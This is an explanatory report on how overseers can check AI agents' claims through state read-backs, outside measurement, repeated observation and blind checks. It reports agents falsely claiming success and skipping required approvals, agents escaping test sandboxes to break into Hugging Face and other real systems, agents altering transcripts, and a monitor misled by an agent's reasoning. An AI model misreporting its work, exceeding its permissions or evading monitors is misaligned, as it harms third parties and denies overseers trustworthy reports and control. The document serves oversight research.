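The expected state has to reflect the rules as well as the request. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a traveler who wants to change a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 runs, the model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money, marked the ticket solved and told the traveler it was done. The records matched the model's report, so an overseer who worked out the expected state from the traveler's request alone would have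 passed all 15 runs.

An agent can reach the correct final state and still break a rule along the way, for example by skipping a mandatory identity check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* cites Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27 to 78 percent of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes. A read-back cannot detect these violations if they leave no mark on the records, so the overseer also needs the transcript or an outside log of the agent's actions.

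### False success with and without a second observer

The same paper, by Laksh Advani, measures false success, mainly in 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In these runs, models from eight families served simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The benchmark counted 8,146 of the runs as successes and 1,730 as failures.

Advani sorted the failures by the agent's closing message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" indicated a false success, and phrases such as "I cannot" indicated an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. The procedure found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Human labels matched these classifications in 91.5 percent of a sample of 200.

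| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success, as a share of failures | False success, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | About 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 48% | About 11% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | About 0.4% |

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the state. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also act on the system and verify its state. Agents may make fewer false claims when somebody else can check the result, but this comparison does not establish that.

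Advani does not call the relationship causal. Only one domain, telecom, had a second observer, and it contained just 15 false successes and differed from the other two domains in other ways. Agents completed 89 percent of the telecom runs but only 78 percent of the others, so the tasks probably differed in kind or difficulty. The wording of the closing messages may differ too, because an agent that guides a customer through a repair has less reason to write that it "successfully" did something. A better test would use the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the state.

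More reasoning by the agent did not remove the need for an outside check. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, had the highest rate of false success, at 79 percent of its failures, while GPT-5.2 had the lowest, at 13 percent. In its false successes, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to use its reasoning to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

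Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents use simulated apps for tasks such as email, payments and shopping. At the end of a run, the agent writes "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with an entry in this field, the agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8 percent). The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs from this figure because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome.

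Those excluded designs show how easily an overseer can mistake the agent's account for evidence of the system's state. The agent wrote the field, so an overseer who read it would only be rereading the agent's claim. The mistake is easy to make because the field is structured and sits in a database, so it looks like a system record.

False claims made up a larger share of failures on the easiest AppWorld tasks (88.2 percent) than on the hardest (70.1 percent). This suggests that an overseer should not expect an agent to admit failing an easy task. It does not mean that agents make more false claims on easy tasks overall, because they may fail those tasks less often.

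### Model judges that read the transcript

Reading the state back requires access and some programming, so an organization may prefer to have another model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on 295 tau2-bench runs. Each judge was given five prompts, including one with a checklist and one that left out everything the agent had written.

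The measure of success was the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Each judge gives every run a score *s* for how likely it is to be a false success. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success receives a higher score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(*s*false > *s*real) + ½ P(*s*false = *s*real).

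A judge's AUROC is 0.5 on average if it guesses and 1 if it ranks every false success above every real one.

The best result from any combination of judge and prompt was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message. When Advani gave Sonnet the full specification of the correct outcome, which the agent had not seen, the result was 0.63.

The judges apparently treated confident wording as a sign of completion. When Advani compared their scores for false successes and honest failures, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, far worse than guessing. The judges usually rated agents that admitted failure as more suspect than agents that falsely claimed success.

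AppWorld agents write no closing message, but the judges did no better there. On 200 failed runs, their best AUROC for telling false successes from honest failures was 0.54. They tended to take a long, complicated series of calls as a sign of success, even if none of the calls had changed anything. A reminder that reading alone cannot complete a task that requires a change raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.39 to 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC, already below chance at 0.37, fell to 0.27 when the prompt included the task and the reminder.

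These judges are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Simple classifiers trained on runs with known outcomes beat the judges by a wide margin, so the transcripts did contain useful signs, and such classifiers can help select runs for human review. The judges also had a harder task than FaithDetector, which did well at matching individual claims in coding reports to the transcript, because they had to infer whether the whole job had succeeded. A read-back avoids that inference for any outcome the records contain.

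### When the agent checks its own work

Many agents already inspect the system before they report. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how far those inspections can be trusted in ten agents that solve tasks through a command line. In each run, model judges found the earliest point at which the agent had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official test on the result to see whether the solution was right when the agent began to check it.

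The agents checked their solutions in 99.53 percent of cases but detected only 61.43 percent of the wrong ones. The best agent detected 71.52 percent and the worst 48.92 percent. When a check reported an error, it was right 92.65 percent of the time, but when it reported none, the solution was correct only 51.52 percent of the time.

That last figure depends heavily on how many first solutions were correct. The averages imply that only about three in ten were. If nine in ten had been correct and the checks had worked equally well, a "no error" result would have been right about 95 percent of the time. The miss rate of nearly 39 percent is more informative, though it may also vary by task.

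The checks still helped the agents, which repaired 49.36 percent of the errors they detected. The share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the run. But a line such as "I verified the change" gives the overseer limited assurance, because an agent that has misunderstood the request may test for the wrong result, and the test will pass.

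### Measuring the result outside the agent's reach

Park and Choi compared an agent's own verdicts with an outside measurement over repeated cycles of work. The agent edited a web app's sign-up pages to increase sign-ups. A simulator then calculated how many of a fixed group of artificial users would sign up. The simulator could read the agent's pages but not change them, and it ran on a network the agent could not reach.

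The researchers tried three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. In the first, they accepted the agent's own word. In the second, they had a stronger model read the pages, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, and told it to reject a change unless it found good evidence. In the third, they kept a change only if the simulator measured more sign-ups. They ran each method three times, with six cycles per run, for a total of 54 cycles.

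The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56 percent of them sign-ups did not increase. The stronger model accepted nine changes, four of which reduced sign-ups, and rejected three of the eight changes that would have increased them. In one case it approved a new header and a list of benefits because they seemed to make signing up easier. Sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. The model could see how long the page was, but the files had no information about how strongly these users would react to the length.

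The pages started at an average of 33.3 sign-ups and ended at 76.7 when the agent judged itself, 86.7 with the stronger model and 113.0 with the simulator. The simulator arrangement never kept a harmful change, as its rule guaranteed. When the agent learned only whether each change had passed, and not the number of sign-ups, the average was almost the same, at 110.0. An overseer may therefore be able to keep the instrument's readings from the agent with little effect on the results.

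A second task tested whether the stronger model lacked ability or information. The pages had to meet five visible requirements, such as an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text, so the files contained everything needed for the verdict. The same model now agreed with the outside measurement every time, accepting every change that met another requirement and rejecting every change that did not. The agent's own approval remained unreliable, as half of the changes it approved achieved nothing.

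This suggests that a capable model can check a claim such as "the page has three steps" by reading the page itself, but needs an outside measurement to check a claim such as "the new page gets more sign-ups". For the second kind of claim, a better model reading the same files may not help much.

The experiment was a small pilot with one agent model, three repetitions and artificial users that the researchers had designed. They also changed their main measure after registering their plans. The original measure counted an accepted change as an error only if it had exactly zero effect. By that definition, none of the three arrangements made an error on the sign-up task, because all the bad changes they accepted did harm. Park and Choi disclose the revision and report both versions. The revised measure makes more sense, but the result needs a larger test.

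Their simulator also shows that a secure instrument can still measure the wrong thing. In one cycle the agent removed the email verification step. The stronger model objected that this would only add unverified sign-ups. The simulator recorded an improvement because it counted all sign-ups, verified or not.

### The other party's records

When an agent acts on somebody else's system, the owner's records can be especially valuable because neither the agent nor its overseer produced them. An unusually serious incident in July 2026 showed this. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The following sequence comes from OpenAI's incident report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

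| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags unusual network activity. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken over an internal service and shuts the service down. Testing resumes on July 7. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
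| July 16 | Hugging Face, which has detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, discloses it. It knows that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behavior in a test. It sees no connection with Hugging Face. |
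| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and contacts Hugging Face again. The two companies' records match. |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved. |

Hugging Face detected and disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. An automated system that uses language models to sort security alerts had flagged the intrusion. Hugging Face then used other AI agents to reconstruct what the intruders had done from more than 17,000 recorded events, but these records did not identify the source.

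OpenAI and Hugging Face each knew part of what had happened, and matching details let them connect the two parts. On July 20, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the network name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had separately linked to its agents.

OpenAI's own instruments had given warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. An independent instrument is of little use if nobody is assigned to follow up its alerts. The company now recommends overlapping, independent controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks.

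The incident also gave a reason not to rely on transcripts alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had made small alterations to roughly 7 percent of the transcripts examined.

Hugging Face is a technology company with good monitoring, but many owners of smaller systems would have noticed nothing. An overseer who expects to need the system owner's records should ask for them before the work begins, since the owner may keep logs only briefly or not at all. In the TLS survey, the company could ask 20 suppliers to save their connection logs for the day of the test. The logs would show whether the agent's client had reached each server and, if detailed enough, which versions of TLS it had offered.

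## Repeating the observation from other clients

For most of the 2,000 servers in the TLS survey, the overseer will have neither the supplier's logs nor an account on the machine, so the remaining option is to connect again from somewhere else. The agent's finding that a server refuses TLS 1.0 came from one client, and another client may get a different response.

### What a response depends on

A web page that looks broken or missing to an agent can look fine to other visitors. The agent may have read an old cached copy, or the site may hide the page from visitors who have not logged in. The site may also block the country that the agent connects from. If the agent sent several hundred requests in a few minutes, the site may have begun to refuse them, so that the last items in a long survey seem to be offline.

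The client may also have reached a different machine. Before connecting to a site, a client looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), and clients in different places can receive different addresses. The same name may lead one client to a server in Frankfurt and another to a server in Singapore with different settings. Inside a company's network, the name may lead to an internal copy instead of the public site.

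Many agents run in a restricted environment that sends all traffic through a proxy. If the proxy blocks a site, it may return its own error page, which the agent can mistake for the site's. Some proxies decrypt traffic to inspect it and then encrypt it again. An agent that tests TLS through one of these proxies is measuring which versions the proxy accepts, and it would get the same result for all 2,000 suppliers.

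The observation is accurate in all these cases. The agent goes wrong when it leaves out the client and reports "my request failed" as "the page is down".

### Sites that treat AI agents differently

Some sites respond differently because the visitor is an AI agent. The security company SPLX built a site that showed one page to ordinary browsers and another to AI tools, including OpenAI's Atlas browser. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) reports that this reliably changed what the tools read. The demonstration does not show that real sites do this.

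*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured how often websites alter their pages for AI agents, using 4,705 popular sites in October 2026. Every web client sends a line of text, the User-Agent, that names the program. The researchers fetched up to three pages from each site under Chrome's name and 14 others, using the same software and network each time. In every round, they also fetched the page as Chrome at the start, at the end and at a random point in between. They counted a page as altered only if it differed from the Chrome copies by more than those copies normally differ from one another.

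| Name the client gave | What the name stands for | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, fetched again | Ordinary browser | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | Ordinary browser | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | No known company | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | Anthropic's fetcher for users' requests | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI's fetcher for users' requests | 21.2% | 4.6% |
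| Googlebot | Google's search crawler | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic's crawler for training data | 27.8% | 4.1% |

An agent that gives an AI company's name therefore risks being refused by roughly one popular site in five. These figures overstate how often sites refuse the companies' own agents, because the researchers were only imitating those agents and many sites block impostors. Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's real fetcher, which connects from addresses the company publishes, to request 180 pages that their imitation had been refused, and it received 77 percent of them. An agent built on open-source software has no such addresses and will probably be refused at rates closer to those in the table.

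A client's name is only part of the reason sites refuse it. In a subset of 1,028 sites, 10.4 percent refused a simple program that used the name Chrome but did not run a full browser, and 19.3 percent refused a full browser that used the name ChatGPT-User.

A site's published policy often gives no warning that the site will refuse a bot. Sites list the bots they do not want in a file called robots.txt, but 88 percent of the refusals of fetchers such as ChatGPT-User came from sites whose file did not exclude those fetchers. Cloudflare and Akamai, intermediaries that handle traffic for many sites, did so for 49 percent of the sites and accounted for 75 percent of the refusals. A year earlier, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, had described blocking by such intermediaries as effective but not yet widely used.

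Altered pages were rarer, and most alterations were not specific to AI. The researchers found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text that browsers did not receive. One, a major news publisher, gave every AI client pages containing a bank's sponsored copy, while browsers and Googlebot received the pages without it. The measurement compared only text, so it would have missed a changed image.

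Refusals had a large effect on what agents told their users. Chen and colleagues had six models answer questions from the page a browser received and from the page the AI client received. When a site had refused the AI client and sent it a block page, the two answers differed materially more often than answers from two browser copies did, by 83 to 100 percentage points depending on the model.

A simple comparison of two copies of a page cannot distinguish special treatment from ordinary changes, such as rotating headlines and updated listings. When the study's researchers compared each page with a single Chrome copy, without allowing for normal variation, they flagged 7.7 to 8.9 percent of sites for the AI names, but they also flagged 7.2 percent when both clients were Chrome.

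### From a finding to a test

The overseer starts by restating the finding as a test that anyone could run. For example, "The contact page is missing" becomes "Request this address without logging in, and record the status code and whether the text includes an email address." The test should specify the exact target, the action and the result that would contradict the agent's finding. It also needs a control, a target for which the overseer already knows the right result, because if a client fails on the control, its result for the real target is not useful.

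The overseer then repeats the test unchanged from the agent's own client to see how much the result varies on its own. In each later run, the overseer changes only one thing.

| What the overseer changes | Likely reasons if the result changes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Normal variation, a temporary fault or a rate limit |
| Software | A limitation of one program, or a site that treats the programs differently |
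| Account | Permissions, personalization or an expired login |
| Network, within the same region | A proxy, a firewall or a block on the agent's address |
| Region | Regional blocking, or a different server behind the same name |
| Time, by a day or more | A real change in the system, or an old copy in a cache |

If a finding has two causes, an overseer who changes one thing at a time can miss both. Suppose a site blocks any client that has an AI name or an address in a cloud data center, and the agent has both. If the overseer changes only the name or only the network, the other still triggers the block, so every run fails and the site appears to be down.

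For this reason, the overseer finishes with a client that shares nothing with the agent's. A colleague could open the page on a phone with a mobile connection, using a different account and typing the address from the original request. If the result differs from the agent's, but changing one thing at a time made no difference, the overseer can change things in pairs. An overseer who is short of time can run this test first and look for the cause only if the result differs.

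Having the agent call itself Chrome would often work, but it would mislead the site's owner and may break the site's terms. In tests from the researchers' campus, 61 percent of the refusals a program received under AI names disappeared when it gave Chrome's name instead. A person with an ordinary browser can make the same comparison honestly.

If every client gets the same result, the finding probably describes the system and not the agent's client. Different results are harder to interpret, but a single completed connection over TLS 1.0 shows that the server accepts that version from at least one place, even if every other client fails. Ten refusals would not rule out the server accepting TLS 1.0 from some other client.

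### How certificate authorities check a domain

Certificate authorities, the companies and nonprofits that issue security certificates for websites, have made this kind of repetition mandatory. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. Before issuing one, the authority must confirm that the applicant controls the domain. It usually asks the applicant to put a particular file or token in an agreed place, such as a path on the website, and then looks for it (Aas, McCarney and Shoemaker, 2020, *Multi-Perspective Validation Improves Domain Validation Security*).

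The certificate authority's view of the website depends on the route its request takes. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and an attacker can use it to announce a false route. *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*, by Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, describes the resulting attack. For a short time, part of the Internet, including the certificate authority, reaches the attacker's server instead of the real one. The attacker applies for a certificate for the victim's domain, and when the authority's request for the token arrives at the attacker's server, the attacker returns the right one. With the certificate, the attacker can impersonate the site and read traffic that its users believe is private.

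Such an attack usually affects only part of the Internet. A request from an unaffected part still reaches the real server, where the missing token exposes the fraud. Dan Wendlandt, David Andersen and Adrian Perrig had used the same idea in 2008 in Perspectives, a system of "notary" servers in different parts of the Internet. The notaries recorded which encryption key each website presented to them, and a user's computer could compare the key it had received with the ones they had recorded.

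Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, began checking domains from several locations in February 2020 and believed it was the first to do so at scale. The check from its own data center and at least two of three remote checks, from Oregon, Ohio and Frankfurt, had to succeed. Birge-Lee and colleagues found that about 1 percent of legitimate requests failed, similar to the rate with a single location. The failures usually came from configuration mistakes and DNS changes that had not yet spread everywhere, and retrying usually worked.

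The practice is now compulsory. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026), an authority has had to use at least four remote locations since June 15, 2026, and the minimum rises to five on December 15. The rule, called Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration, has several other parts that an overseer could copy:

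- With two to five remote locations, at most one may fail to confirm the result. With six or more, two may fail.
- Locations must be at least 500 kilometers apart, and those that confirm the result must lie in the service areas of at least two regional Internet registries, the bodies that allocate addresses in different parts of the world.
- Locations may not share a DNS cache, because an attacker who corrupted it would mislead all of them.
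- An authority may retry at once after a failure, but it may not count confirmations from the earlier attempt.

The number of permitted failures matters as much as the number of locations. Suppose that an attack has already fooled the authority's main location and would fool each of *n* remote locations with probability *q*, independently. If the rule tolerates *a* failures to confirm, the attacker gets a certificate with probability

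P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *n* − *a* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* locations from *n*. If *q* is one half, the attack succeeds 31 percent of the time against four locations and 19 percent against five. It succeeds 34 percent of the time against six, because the rule then tolerates two failures.

Requiring all five locations to agree would cut the attacker's chance to 3 percent, but it would also reject more legitimate requests. If each location fails 2 percent of the time for innocent reasons, unanimity would reject nearly 10 percent of legitimate requests, compared with about 0.4 percent under the present rule. These figures illustrate the trade-off but do not estimate the actual risk, because real attacks tend to fool neighboring locations together. That is also a good reason to keep the locations far apart.

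Birge-Lee and colleagues also measured the protection by combining simulations with real but harmless attacks on their own test domains. They concluded that the Let's Encrypt system would stop the vast majority of BGP attacks. Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2023) found in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* that adding locations and requiring all of them to agree, which is stricter than the arrangement in force, could raise resilience to over 99 percent.

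Attackers can also exploit whatever the locations have in common. *Let's Attack Let's Encrypt*, a 2021 Black Hat talk, pointed out that Let's Encrypt chose its locations from a small, fixed set, which helped an attacker weaken the check. A false route that spread across the Internet would divert traffic from every location at once, although public monitoring services would probably detect it.

The larger limitation for an overseer is that the rule changes only where the check runs. Every location can run the same program, as they did at Let's Encrypt. Five copies of the agent's OpenSSL client on five continents would all have failed to connect over TLS 1.0, and their agreement would have looked like strong evidence.

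### Reproducing a reported software flaw

Security researchers follow the same method when an AI model reports a flaw in a program. The report should include the program's exact version and an input that triggers the problem. A reviewer installs that version on a clean machine, supplies the input and sees whether the program fails as described. The clean installation matters because the agent may have changed the code, used unusual settings or left files behind, any of which could cause a failure that users would never see.

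The largest published set of results comes from Anthropic (2026), whose dashboard tracks flaws that its Claude models found in open-source software. By November 2, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these, reproducing each issue and judging whether it was real. They had confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent.

The "confirmed" findings in this rate include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the program's maintainers do not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Anthropic also prioritizes the findings that seem most serious, so the rate may not hold for unreviewed candidates.

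A flaw can be real but less severe than the model rated it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They found that 90.6 percent were real but only 62.4 percent deserved either rating.

In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, describe their own assessment of 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Anthropic's scanning service sent them these reports in November 2026, with the means to reproduce the problems. The maintainers agreed that 41 of the 45 were real problems, or 91 percent, which is close to the outside firms' rate, but they accepted only five as security vulnerabilities. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not even bugs. The remaining report described correct code as flawed and proposed a change that would have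 introduced the weakness it described.

The curl project had recently raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, which explains part of the gap, but the same pattern had appeared earlier in the year. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and the security team accepted one. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned. In Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, curl's lead developer wrote that one of that week's seven new reports had proved to be a vulnerability. Most of the recent reports had involved AI.

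Reproducing a finding on a clean machine is a good way to confirm that a program behaves as the agent described. It cannot establish whether the behavior is a vulnerability, because that depends on what the program is supposed to do and how people use it.

### Supplier 731 again

The corrected entry for supplier 731 recorded only that one OpenSSL client had failed to connect. To test whether the server accepts TLS 1.0, the overseer writes: "Connect to the address on the company's supplier list and offer only TLS 1.0. If the connection completes over TLS 1.0, record that the server accepts it. If the server sends an alert or closes the connection, record a refusal. If the client never sends the offer, record that no test took place." A second test does the same for TLS 1.1.

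As a control, the overseer sets up a server known to accept both versions. The agent's client fails to connect to that server too, so the fault evidently lies on the agent's side. The overseer has learned this without contacting the supplier.

The overseer changes only the software, running a properly configured scanner on the agent's machine. Supplier 731's server completes a connection over TLS 1.0 and refuses TLS 1.1. The original software still fails to connect from a different network, so the agent's network can't be the only cause. The account makes no difference, because the client and server agree on the TLS version before anyone logs in. The next day, a colleague in another country runs a scanner with its own encryption library from a home connection and also finds that the server accepts TLS 1.0 but not 1.1.

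The overseer should correct the wrong entry, and all 600 servers need another test because the agent used the same faulty client for all of them. Testing that client on the control server before the survey began would have taken less work.

### Errors that every client repeats

The same procedure would not correct the agent's mistake about the ten servers whose refusal alerts it read as acceptance. A client in another country, using different software and a different network, would receive the same alerts, and a colleague who interpreted them as the agent did would confirm the mistake. Writing down in advance what counts as acceptance helps only if the person who writes it knows what an alert means.

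An agent can read the connection correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Some servers accept old versions of TLS only to show visitors a page telling them to update their software. A supplier with such a server may refuse to exchange any of the company's data until the client upgrades. Every client would still find that the server accepts TLS 1.0, and the agent might wrongly conclude that the supplier still uses it to send the company's data. Similarly, an agent that has mistaken a real company for a fictional target would get consistent responses from the company's servers on every network it tried.

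## Giving the checker the evidence without the agent's conclusion

The agent mistook ten refusal alerts for acceptance. The alerts would look the same from any client, so someone else has to read them. The overseer could forward the ten outputs to a colleague with the note "These servers accept TLS 1.0, please confirm." A busy colleague sees ten replies from ten servers, which roughly matches the note, and confirms. If the overseer asked what each server did instead, the colleague would have to find out what the alert meant.

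Asking the question that way is a blind check, in which a person or model sees the evidence but not the agent's conclusion.

### How the conclusion changes the check

Suppose a colleague reads 2,000 outputs, of which the agent has misread 100. Working alone, the colleague would miss 10 percent of the agent's errors and wrongly contradict 3 percent of its correct readings. Now suppose the overseer prints the agent's conclusion beside each output, and the colleague simply adopts it in a share *a* of cases. If *m* and *f* are the miss rate and false alarm rate of the colleague working alone, the new rates are

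miss rate = *a* + (1 − *a*)*m*,

false alarm rate = (1 − *a*)*f*.

If *a* is one half, the colleague misses 55 of the 100 errors instead of 10 and raises about 29 false alarms instead of 57. Agreement with the agent rises from 93 to 96 percent. An overseer who looked only at the agreement rate would find the second check more reassuring, even though it catches fewer than half of the errors.

Language models that act as judges are also open to this influence. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting only the agents' reasoning, with every action and observation unchanged, raised judges' false positive rates by up to 90 percent.

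### A monitor with and without the agent's reasoning

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes a comparison in which one monitor read the same actions with and without the agent's reasoning. The assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to attack a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

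In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. After the test environment shut down its target machine, an internal research model decided that the internet it could reach was a replica and broke into an unrelated company's system. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable, tried and failed to abort the task, and then entered a third party's machine.

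Anthropic later checked three of the transcripts with one of its monitors, a model that flags agent actions that look like sabotage or extreme recklessness. When the monitor could see Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly called the environment a simulation, it flagged about 1 percent of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user turns, tool calls and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Anthropic concludes that the reasoning had led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted, and that the monitor would probably have missed the incident.

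The tool results were the same both times, so a lack of evidence cannot explain the missing flags. But this is a single transcript, and the comparison does not show how many harmless actions the monitor would flag without the reasoning. That number matters because a monitor that flagged half the actions in every cybersecurity exercise would be of little use.

### The same evidence without the history

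Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize signs of a real system. It showed each tool result separately to fresh instances of the model, which had no memory of the run, and asked whether the result came from a real or simulated system. The fresh instances judged 79 percent of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only three results, about 1 percent, as real. It had described 72 percent as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27 percent were real.

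This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers directly asked the fresh instances a question that the original model had seldom considered. The research model provides a fairer test, since it spent part of its run investigating whether the internet was real. During that part, it read 31 percent of the evidence as real, while a fresh instance read 66 percent of the same evidence that way. Neither 79 nor 66 percent is an accuracy score, because a good simulation imitates a real system, and a reader who sees one result alone may take either for real.

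The fresh instances were copies of the same model, but their context did not include the false statement in the prompt, the earlier conclusion or the many actions that followed from it. An overseer with access to only one model can therefore gain some independence by starting a new conversation, although this will not catch errors that the model makes every time.

Questioning the agent during its run is less reliable. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this in about 88 percent of its answers shortly after it committed to uploading the package. The share fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, at about action 1,400. It jumped to about 40 percent after the harness replaced the long history with a summary for the second time. The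 answers also depended on the supposed audience. The model acknowledged possible harm 13 percent of the time under the ordinary wording and 27 percent when Anthropic described the question as private.

### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

People who investigate an incident can adopt the agent's conclusion too. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." It argued that the models had believed, perhaps reasonably, that the real systems were simulations. Anthropic based this claim on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

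A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the explanation: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In September the company withdrew the July account and wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed."

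Part of the new evidence came from editing the transcript and rerunning the model from the edited point. Adding clearer signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. If the model had attacked only because it believed the target was simulated, that share should have fallen. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by that route, although in 22 percent of runs it then looked for a simulated alternative. The belief may therefore have contributed to the attack, but less than the model's reasoning suggested.

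In July, Anthropic also cited the research model as an encouraging case because it stopped when it recognized a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that in simulated replications, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Visible reasoning is also becoming less dependable as evidence more generally. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

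### Deleting one clause from a report

Anthropic removed all of the reasoning from one transcript. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) removed a single clause from the reports in thousands of simulated cases, which gives much better evidence about cause.

The simulation was a supply chain with six steps: raw material certification, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, distributor intake, and shop intake. Each step had its own agent, which saw only what its own server gave it and filed a report. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. He ran a matching version of each case without the defect. The agents were GPT-4.1 mini in one set of 57,600 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in another. A different model, Qwen3-30B, acted as auditor and had to name the step where the defect entered.

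Arslan designed the study to answer another question. The instructions made agents either individually responsible or jointly responsible, and the registered hypothesis was that the difference in how often agents raised an alarm under the two would widen as more companies shared the chain. The difference did not widen; the estimates were about one percentage point for each model, in opposite directions, and both confidence intervals included zero. The work on the deleted clause was exploratory, so it needs more caution than a registered test, although Arslan fixed the plans for two later replications before collecting their data.

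Each report stated whether the agent had raised an alarm, what kind of anomaly it had found, which step it suspected and what it had observed. In 59.5 percent of the audited GPT-4.1 mini runs, no agent had named the anomaly's true origin. When the auditor read the reports from those runs, it found the origin in only 4.1 percent of them. Guessing at random among the five possible steps would have been right 20 percent of the time, so the auditor was evidently following the agents' wrong suggestions. When it read the raw documentation for the same runs instead, it found the origin in 60.3 percent.

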